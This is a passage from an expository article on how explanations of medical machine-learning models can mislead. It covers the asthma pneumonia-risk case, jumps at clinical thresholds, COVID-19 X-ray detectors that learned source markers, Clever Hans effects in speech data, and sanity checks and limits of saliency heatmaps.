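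The new model repeated the asthma finding. The graphs are the model, so no separate explanation can misdescribe it. Readers can still infer too much from one graph, because each shows a feature's contribution with the others held fixed. (Suppressor variables, like the packaging weight in the parcel example, can get a misleading sign for this reason.) One of the 46 features is the patient's number of diseases, counted from a list of ten that includes asthma, so having asthma changes two terms. If the asthma term subtracts 0.2 but the extra disease adds 0.3, the predicted risk goes up. A negative asthma term might mean only that asthma is less dangerous than most of the other diseases on the list. The old rule mentioned asthma alone, so it is separate evidence that asthma patients did die less often.

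### Why fewer asthma patients died

The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. According to Caruana, their explanation for the lower risk of death was that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital sooner, where staff treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other patients.

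The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death at home | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of death on an ordinary ward | 15% | 12% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 6% | 5% |
| Share of admitted patients sent to intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 admitted patients | 69 | 113 |

Asthma raises the risk of death in every setting. But 900 of the 1,000 asthma patients go to intensive care, where 54 die, and 15 of the other 100 die on the ward. Among the patients without asthma, 5 die in intensive care and 108 on the ward. A model trained only on the last row will learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit and sent the asthma patients home, 300 of them would die instead of 69.

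An insurer, however, would use the model to set prices and reserves, so it needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. For that purpose, 69 and 113 are the right numbers. Caruana concludes that whether the data and the model are right or wrong depends on how they are used. Even the insurer can rely on the pattern only while hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way.

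Accuracy on held-out patients can't reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care. To estimate the first row of the table, researchers would need patients whom doctors had treated at home, and the database contained none. Ambrosino and colleagues warned about this in 1995. Cooper and colleagues said they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption is likely to fail for asthma patients. A trial that sent patients home at random would provide the missing numbers, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it would be unethical. Caruana gave a simpler example in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records contain no information about what happens to those patients without aspirin.

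This is reading 4, a real pattern with another cause. The model was clearly unsafe for deciding admissions, but the explanation for the pattern is less certain. In Caruana's account, the doctors said that the pattern was "probably" real. The 46 features describe the patient's condition early in the stay and not the treatment, so they could not show whether asthma patients received better care or whether that care saved them. Hospitals may also have admitted people with asthma as a precaution when their pneumonia was mild, in which case fewer of them would have died even with ordinary treatment. Medical knowledge from elsewhere, rather than any test on these data, rules out a protective effect of asthma itself.

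### Other terms that looked wrong

The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated these effects from the same patients. The odds of death were about 30% lower with chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. In his 2017 talk, Caruana added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and he took this as confirmation that the team had been right not to use a network they couldn't inspect.

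Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and intensive care also explained these terms, but wanted further investigation before changing them. The disease count could partly explain the term for chronic lung disease, which has no separate rule as asthma did.

Chest pain is a harder case. In the 2015 paper, the feature is a "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient with a heart condition who already sees doctors regularly. But in Cooper and colleagues' list of variables, it is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Other studies had linked this symptom to survival. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Clinical Evidence Handbook* cites a review of 33,148 patients in which the odds of death were twice as high without pleuritic pain as with it (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 3.30).

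Perhaps the pain makes people seek help sooner. If so, the model could reasonably predict a lower risk for them, because they already have that advantage when a doctor decides whether to admit them. The same is true of asthma patients who arrive early. The pattern is misleading for an admission decision to the extent that it reflects the benefit of care that patients receive only if they are admitted.

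Some odd curves came from the way the hospitals' records were coded. The database used zero both for a normal result and for a missing one. The heart rate curve, for example, was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where there was no data. Caruana and colleagues found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range and 91% of all patients had a zero. The model also gave a low risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The zero might equally mean that the result was normal, and the database doesn't distinguish the two.

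### Editing a curve

An additive model is easy to repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions overall. If the asthma term lowers the odds of death by 20%, deleting it raises an asthma patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 12%. But deleting the term treats asthma as harmless, and the doctors believed it was dangerous. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of how dangerous asthma is, which has to come from outside the database.

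Another option is to leave asthma out of the model from the start. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to develop a scoring system that doctors use to decide on admission. Its scoring items, as listed by the medical reference site FPnotebook, include cancer and liver disease but neither asthma nor chronic lung disease. The developers also checked the rule on a group that included outpatients, whom the original database did not include.

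Caruana argues against leaving suspect features out when training a model. Other features, such as wheezing, are correlated with asthma, so a model trained without the asthma feature can still learn some of the same pattern through them, where it is harder to notice. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he recommends letting the model become "as biased as it can be" and editing it afterwards.

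An editor may delete something true from the model. In the 2015 model, the risk of death fell slightly after the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues thought this was probably noise, because the data included very few people that old, but they also mentioned that people who live so long may be unusually robust. The slides show the curve "fixed" so that it never falls with age. If people who live past 100 are unusually robust, this edit made the model worse. Deleting the chest pain term could be a more serious mistake, given the evidence from other studies.

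Test accuracy is little help in deciding whether to keep an edit, because it can fall both when an edit makes the model safer and when it removes real medical knowledge. Researchers need evidence about what caused the pattern. An expert's surprise is not enough, particularly because experts tend to favour explanations that fit what they already believe.

### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues use the same kind of surprise to study treatment. If treatment distorts the relation between a patient's condition and the risk of death, the distortions may reveal something about the treatment. The subtitle of their 2022 preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, was about avoiding dangerous AI recommendations. The 2025 version focuses more on what doctors could learn about their own practice.

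Suppose doctors treat everyone whose blood test is above a threshold c and nobody below it. Let u(x) be the risk of death without treatment at test result x, and v(x) the risk with treatment. The observed risk follows u up to c and v after it, so it changes by v(c) − u(c) at the threshold. If the risk is 20% just below c and 12% just above, patients just below would have done better with treatment, and the threshold is too high. The threshold should be where u(c) = v(c), so that the risk doesn't jump. When doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the jump becomes a hump, where the risk rises and then falls. Lengerich and colleagues produced both shapes in simulations with several kinds of treatment benefit.

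They then searched for these shapes in the 1980s pneumonia database and three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They fitted an additive model to each of the four datasets and tested each model's curves in two ways. The MIMIC versions had 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations.

To test for a jump at a threshold, they replaced the step in the curve f with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a smoothed curve f̃, and compared how well the two fit the observed outcomes:

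T = ℓ(f | X, Y) − ℓ(f̃ | X, Y),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, X the patients' features and Y their outcomes. A large positive T favours the jump. To test for a hump, they calculated the slope around each threshold and used a standard statistical method to find places where its sign changes. They kept only the peaks, because a dip usually just marks the healthy range. In both tests, repeated resampling of the patients showed how uncertain the result was.

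Their main example is creatinine, another waste product that the kidneys remove. Higher levels indicate kidney trouble and raise a patient's score on APACHE II, a widely used measure of severity in intensive care. In the newest version of MIMIC, however, the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis protects the patients with the highest levels and that more patients with moderately high levels should receive it. Sodium followed a similar pattern in all three versions of MIMIC. The risk began to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145.

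The asthma case had no treatment records like these, only the doctors' explanation. Changes over time also suggest that medical practice caused some of the shapes. In the oldest version of MIMIC, the risk rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but the rise was smaller in later versions. Jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, although one at 80 remained. Human biology stayed the same over those decades, while treatment changed and the mix of patients may have too.

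The tests can show that a jump or hump exists but not its cause. In his slides, Caruana attributes jumps at round numbers "almost always" to human behaviour or policy, but the behaviour may be how people recorded readings rather than how they treated patients. *End-digit preference bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, describes how people round readings to 0 or 5, or to one side of a treatment threshold, especially with older analogue devices. Such rounding could affect a jump at a systolic blood pressure of 80 in the 1980s pneumonia data, but it is a less likely explanation for creatinine and sodium, which laboratory machines measure.

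The creatinine example has a different weakness. Lengerich and colleagues report that patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower risk than patients with healthy levels. Dialysis can replace some kidney function, but it is hard to see how it would make someone safer than a person with healthy kidneys. Two other explanations could contribute. The creatinine curve shows what creatinine adds after the model accounts for blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, so some of the danger of kidney failure may appear in the blood urea nitrogen curve. Patients with very high creatinine may also often have long-standing kidney disease that is stable on regular dialysis, while a moderate level may more often mean that the kidneys are failing suddenly.

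Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies can establish that the thresholds cause deaths. A randomised trial of about 3,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, STARRT-AKI (2020), found that starting dialysis early did not reduce deaths. The trial did not select patients by the creatinine range in question, so it is not a direct test, but its result makes it less likely that wider use of dialysis would save many patients in that range. The hump in the creatinine curve may well be real, but what Lengerich and colleagues conclude from it about treatment is still a hypothesis.

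## COVID-19 detectors that read the source of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported impressive results. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, at the University of Washington, suspected that such networks had learned something other than the disease, and describe their audit in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model typical of dozens of published ones, then varied it slightly, because randomness in training can produce different models from the same procedure. They audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays.

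X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce because the disease was new, and the positive and negative images came from different sources. A news item from the university's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding". If every positive image comes from source A and every negative one from source B, any consistent difference between A and B, such as the style of the lettering, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A network can then classify even held-out images from A and B correctly by recognising their source.

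Oh and Jin, who use the study as their main example, report that the networks predicted well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Milder cases or different labelling at those hospitals could have caused the drop without any fault in the networks, so it mattered what the networks were responding to. Heatmaps highlighted the laterality markers (letters or metal tokens that identify the side of the body), the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The heatmaps did not distinguish these regions from a cloudy patch of lung, so the researchers needed to know what radiologists look at and where the images had come from to judge whether the regions were relevant to the diagnosis.

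They then tested the markers directly, much as the earlier team had moved the copyright tag. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Almost any edit changes the output a little, and the random patches show how much of the change comes from editing alone. They are an imperfect control because most are probably less conspicuous than a marker. But together with the drop at new hospitals, where the markers no longer matched the diagnosis, the swap strongly supports reading 3, a shortcut.

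*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined the datasets instead of the finished detectors. It used models that each detect one suspected cue. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, a detector could use that cue as a shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, sharpness and contrast each separated the two groups. Neither did so in three collections that medical professionals curated, although those may contain untested cues.

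### Why training favours shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues point out that an image classifier can use any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart, even one that has little to do with what defines them. They also argue that cross-entropy, the usual training objective, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

For one image, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network guessing between two labels has p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If a marker in the corner raises p to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. Learning to recognise diseased lungs could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.01, so training will barely adjust the network in that direction. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light means food, it sometimes fails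 to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

Whether a predictor counts as simple depends partly on the network's design. The network that sorted stars from moons by position was fully connected, so each pixel had its own weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut, but it could still learn to recognise a marker.

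More data seldom removes a shortcut, because large datasets have systematic biases too. With ten times as many X-rays from the same two sources, the markers would be just as informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether a model does better than it should without access to the intended features. Several medical studies have in effect done this, and the results were striking.

### Predicting pneumonia from the hospital

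Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

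This information was useful because the labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking images by hospital alone gave a score of 0.861, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. For a ranking with only two levels, the score is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

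A pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both. When tested on each system separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They kept the overall rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the systems.

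| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Its scores on images from Indiana did not improve. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the scores from the training hospitals are enough to show that the network improved by using a difference the researchers had created.

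Covering the laterality markers would not have fixed this. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not necessarily prevent the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common, from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images had reversed brightness. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

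### Beer, refried beans and silence

In another study, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which they chose because X-rays should not reveal either (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks were more accurate than the researchers thought they should be, although Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls the accuracy only "moderate".

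The researchers attributed the networks' predictions to cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site, not to any effect of beans on the knee. Preventing the networks from using one cue helped only marginally, because they used others instead. In separate work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between clinical centres, so a network that recognises the centre has some information about the patient. Some of the signal may also be real. If beer drinkers in the study were more often men, or heavier, a network could detect those traits in the knee without detecting any effect of beer, which would be closer to reading 4. In either case, accuracy alone is poor evidence of a medical discovery.

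Audio recordings can have the same problem. Researchers have often developed dementia tests using the Pitt corpus, a set of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) kept only the silences, joined them together and trained a network on the result. The network was right 98.9% of the time, slightly more often than with the full recordings. They did not give it the lengths of the pauses, although longer pauses could be a genuine symptom.

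They repeated the experiment on Mandarin recordings of the same task, and again after removing steady background noise and evening out the volume. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Recordings | Original | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, everything | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Pitt, participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Pitt, silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, everything | 81.0% | 80.7% |
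| Mandarin, participant's speech only | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Mandarin, silence only | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Cleaning removed most of the information from the Pitt silences but hardly affected the Mandarin results, so it probably did not destroy much genuine evidence of dementia. In another test, a network trained only on the participants' voices in the Pitt corpus could tell from the *interviewer's* voice whether the participant had Alzheimer's, with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Liu and colleagues conclude that background noise and other recording conditions differed between participants with and without Alzheimer's. They did not identify the exact source of the noise, but the evidence for a shortcut is firm.

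Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for the same fault in five other collections of clinical speech. They report that classifiers given only silence frequently matched or beat those given the full recordings. They used the weighted F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On TORGO, a collection for dysarthria (a disorder of muscle control that affects speech), classification with features from a large speech network scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full audio. In a collection of stuttered speech, a classifier used silence alone to identify where recordings were made, with a score of 0.89.

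The other collections give weaker support. For depression, classifiers scored 0.74 on both silence and full audio, but only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed. Labelling everybody "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so neither result is much better than no detection. On the two Parkinson's collections, classifiers using the same features did clearly worse on silence than on full audio (0.46 against 0.74, and 0.65 against 0.75). TORGO has just 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues or shown that the cues account for all of the performance. The audit is a good reason to test silence routinely, but it does not show that the other collections are as badly affected as the Pitt corpus.

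Removing the relevant part of the data can also fail to expose a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) describes experiments that masked regions of medical images. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays but no sign of them on eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. A network may rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

### When the confounder is the same everywhere

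Testing at new hospitals exposed the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on markers, because the markers there no longer matched the diagnosis. The same audit is the source of Oh and Jin's example of a misleading feature that stays predictive everywhere, the positioning of patients. The direction of the X-ray beam explains part of the difference in positioning between sick and healthy patients, but the rest was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. The performance that remained at the new hospitals may therefore come partly from positioning, and can't all count as detection of disease.

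Zech and colleagues had raised a similar worry. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to detect the tube. It could do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

Oh and Jin argue that validation cannot distinguish a model that detects disease from one that detects positioning if the two features agree for every patient anyone can test. The models then make identical predictions, and because a validation score depends only on the predictions and the true outcomes, they get identical scores under any formula. Adding another hospital would reveal the problem, as it did with the markers, only if the features disagreed for some patients there, which the assumption rules out.

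The altered image and the unusual ward mentioned in the first section would separate the two models as follows:

- **Edit an image.** Researchers add signs of disease to a healthy patient's X-ray and leave the positioning alone. A model that detects disease should change its answer, and one that relies on positioning should not.
- **Find a ward with one positioning protocol.** If staff position everyone identically, positioning carries no information about who is sick. A model that relies on it can do no better than guess.

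Both tests need knowledge from outside the model. The editor has to know what the disease looks like, and whoever chooses the ward has to know that its protocol breaks the link.

*RoentMod* (2026) puts the first idea into practice with a generator that adds a chosen abnormality to real chest X-rays. When it added one abnormality, existing models often raised their predictions for others too, which suggests that they use one disease as a cue for another. However, the test is reliable only if the edit changes nothing else that could affect the prediction. A generator trained on ordinary hospital images might shift the shoulders slightly while adding pneumonia, and so reproduce the confounder that the researchers hoped to remove.

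Oh and Jin's example is deliberately extreme. Real associations usually have exceptions, and a hospital probably has a few sick patients whom somebody positioned in the "healthy" way. Researchers who suspect positioning can look for those patients and score them separately. In an ordinary validation study, a handful of exceptions would barely affect the average. What helps is a small number of well-chosen cases, and choosing them requires a suspicion about what to look for. (A later section takes up whether heatmaps can supply that suspicion when nobody has it already.)

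### A perfect model that works differently

Oh and Jin's last case, which has no confounder, is the pair of perfect models from the first section. Only one of the models works the way the disease does, but both pass the edited-image and special-ward tests, so those tests cannot tell them apart.

A scientist with the matching model who trusts a faithful explanation of it will reach a true conclusion about how the disease works, but a colleague with the other model would have equally good grounds for a false one. Oh and Jin infer that the first scientist's belief is true by luck and is therefore not knowledge.

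A scientist could try to prevent this by building known causes into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that this can exclude confounders such as positioning, but argue that the structure then comes from the scientist's assumptions and not from the model's success. Any step the assumptions leave open can still work differently in the model than in the patient.

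Another objection comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Oh and Jin associate this view with the philosopher Durán. It implies that a model's long record of correct predictions justifies belief in its next prediction, even if nobody has shown that the model works the way the body does. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about mechanism, because different mechanisms could produce the same correct answers.

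This reply supports the positioning model less than it may seem to, because that model's record, though also excellent, covers only patients whom staff positioned in the usual way. If hospitals adopted a new positioning protocol, the model's predictions could fail even though the disease hadn't changed. So to know when the record still applies, even a doctor with no interest in mechanisms needs some idea of what the model relies on.

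<!-- Note for the editor: S5 (the DeGrave paper) is not used. The refusal quoted in the researcher's note, "do not look for it under another address", appears to cover the paper itself, so the study is told from S2, S4 and S16. If the paper is cleared, its data sources, scores and patch counts can be added. -->

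## Explanations that look convincing on untrained networks

A heatmap can help show what a model relies on only if the heatmap depends on the model. An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. In a photograph of a bird, it picks out the beak, the eye and the outline of the wings. Anyone who thought the resulting image came from a bird classifier could easily accept it as an explanation.

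Researchers test for such explanations by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing, usually one with the same design but random weights. If the heatmap hardly changes, its content must come from the photograph, the network's design or the method itself. The heatmap may still be correct, because a good bird classifier probably does respond to the beak, but it is not evidence of what the network learned. Researchers call this test a sanity check, and a method has to pass it before its output can be informative.

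### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two checks on common heatmap methods. In the first, they replaced the weights of an image classifier trained on ImageNet with random numbers, in 17 stages from the block of layers nearest the output back to the input. After each stage they made new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

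Most of the methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly.

| Method | How it makes the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows the gradient at each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
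| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the input | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the pixels | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Failed |

The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why the maps stayed the same.

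With the two mixed methods, a person could still make out the bird after several blocks had random weights. The scores stayed similar in size but their signs changed, so someone looking only at which parts light up would miss the difference. With the signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Gradient × input can look convincing on an untrained network because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero for a black background. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a picture of a digit have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2, the method gives 0, 0, 2.7 and −1.6. If a random network's gradients are −1, 4, −2 and 3, it gives 0, 0, −1.8 and 2.4. In both cases, the digit stands out from the background. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation,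 the family of methods behind the horse heatmaps, is equivalent to gradient × input in simple networks, so it has the same weakness.

The architecture of a convolutional network can also produce edges in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, passes the outputs through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby outputs are above zero. In a uniform area these outputs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge because some outputs are above zero and others are not. This happens with a random filter as well as a trained one.

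In the label check, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the training set right. These networks had memorised the answers and could only guess on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of networks trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but still highlighted most of the digit. Maps from the two mixed methods also still showed the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations of a working classifier.

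### Objections to the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly determined the outcome. The digit pictures contain nothing but the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network should highlight it, and an untrained network will also respond mostly to it. The two maps then agree because of the images rather than the method. Many ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

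Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from the correct map for an untrained one. In one task, a network had to detect whether a digit was missing its bottom half. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With guided backpropagation, the maps for an untrained network covered both photographs, while the map for the trained network highlighted the espresso. The method's maps therefore depend at least sometimes on what a network has learned, and on these tasks Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer the plain gradient. They relied mainly on looking at example maps, which the 2018 paper had warned against, but they knew in advance what a correct map should show.

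In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by the randomisation check. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in such rankings. They instead compared methods by blurring the patches that each heatmap rated highest and measuring how far the class score fell. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This order is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation check.

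They trace part of the conflict to noise. Researchers often compare the maps before and after randomisation with a similarity index that includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose a method ignores the network and outputs random noise. The covariance between any two of its maps is about zero, so with variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score on a test that rewards maps for changing when the network changes. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which helps the plain gradient pass.

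The other problem is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it working. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant after passing through random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that, for a single neuron, if one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution under random weights. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising a single layer left the outputs largely the same, so a faithful heatmap should also stay largely the same.

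Neither paper disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend treating the check as pass or fail, and point out that integrated gradients passes when researchers keep the signs. A later rerun, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), similarly found that every method that does not modify the gradients was sensitive to random weights.

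Given these objections, a pass means little because pure noise can pass, but a failure still matters for the images on which it occurred. Guided backpropagation can distinguish an espresso from a baboon, but for a photograph of a bird it gave the same picture with a random network as with a trained one, so that picture is not evidence of what the network learned. The objection about intact lower layers doesn't explain this result, because the maps persisted even when every layer was random. The practical lesson is to run the check on one's own model and images rather than rely on a list of approved methods.

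### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A method that passes may still not help find a shortcut. The auditors of the COVID-19 detectors already suspected a shortcut when they began. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when nobody has a particular shortcut in mind.

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a false cue to the images in one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

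They then measured the similarity of heatmaps on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, when compared with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The sound network's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal, so the tag was highlighted considerably even when the network wasn't using it, much as the watermarks were in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the testers knew about the cue.

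An engineer who does not suspect a tag may look only at X-rays without one. For these, the faulty and sound networks' maps had a similarity of 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so the fault hardly showed. With the other three methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has no sound network for comparison, and a different map of an untagged hand does not reveal that a tag is the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, but it also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it has the same practical difficulty.

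Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of an image. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on concepts the user has listed, such as stripes. Influence rankings show the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

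| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so people became less keen on it but didn't reject it. Influence rankings made them equally lukewarm about the sound model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, and concept scores can reveal a false cue only if someone has included it in the list of concepts.

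*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that heatmaps could identify a misleading background but could not reliably distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. The testers knew about the background beforehand. Heatmaps sometimes reveal problems nobody expected, as when researchers spotted the copyright tag in the horse pictures, but that tag was visible, appeared in the pictures they examined, and obviously had nothing to do with horses. A blurred background or a slight difference between scanners has none of these advantages.

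### Probes and the dead salmon

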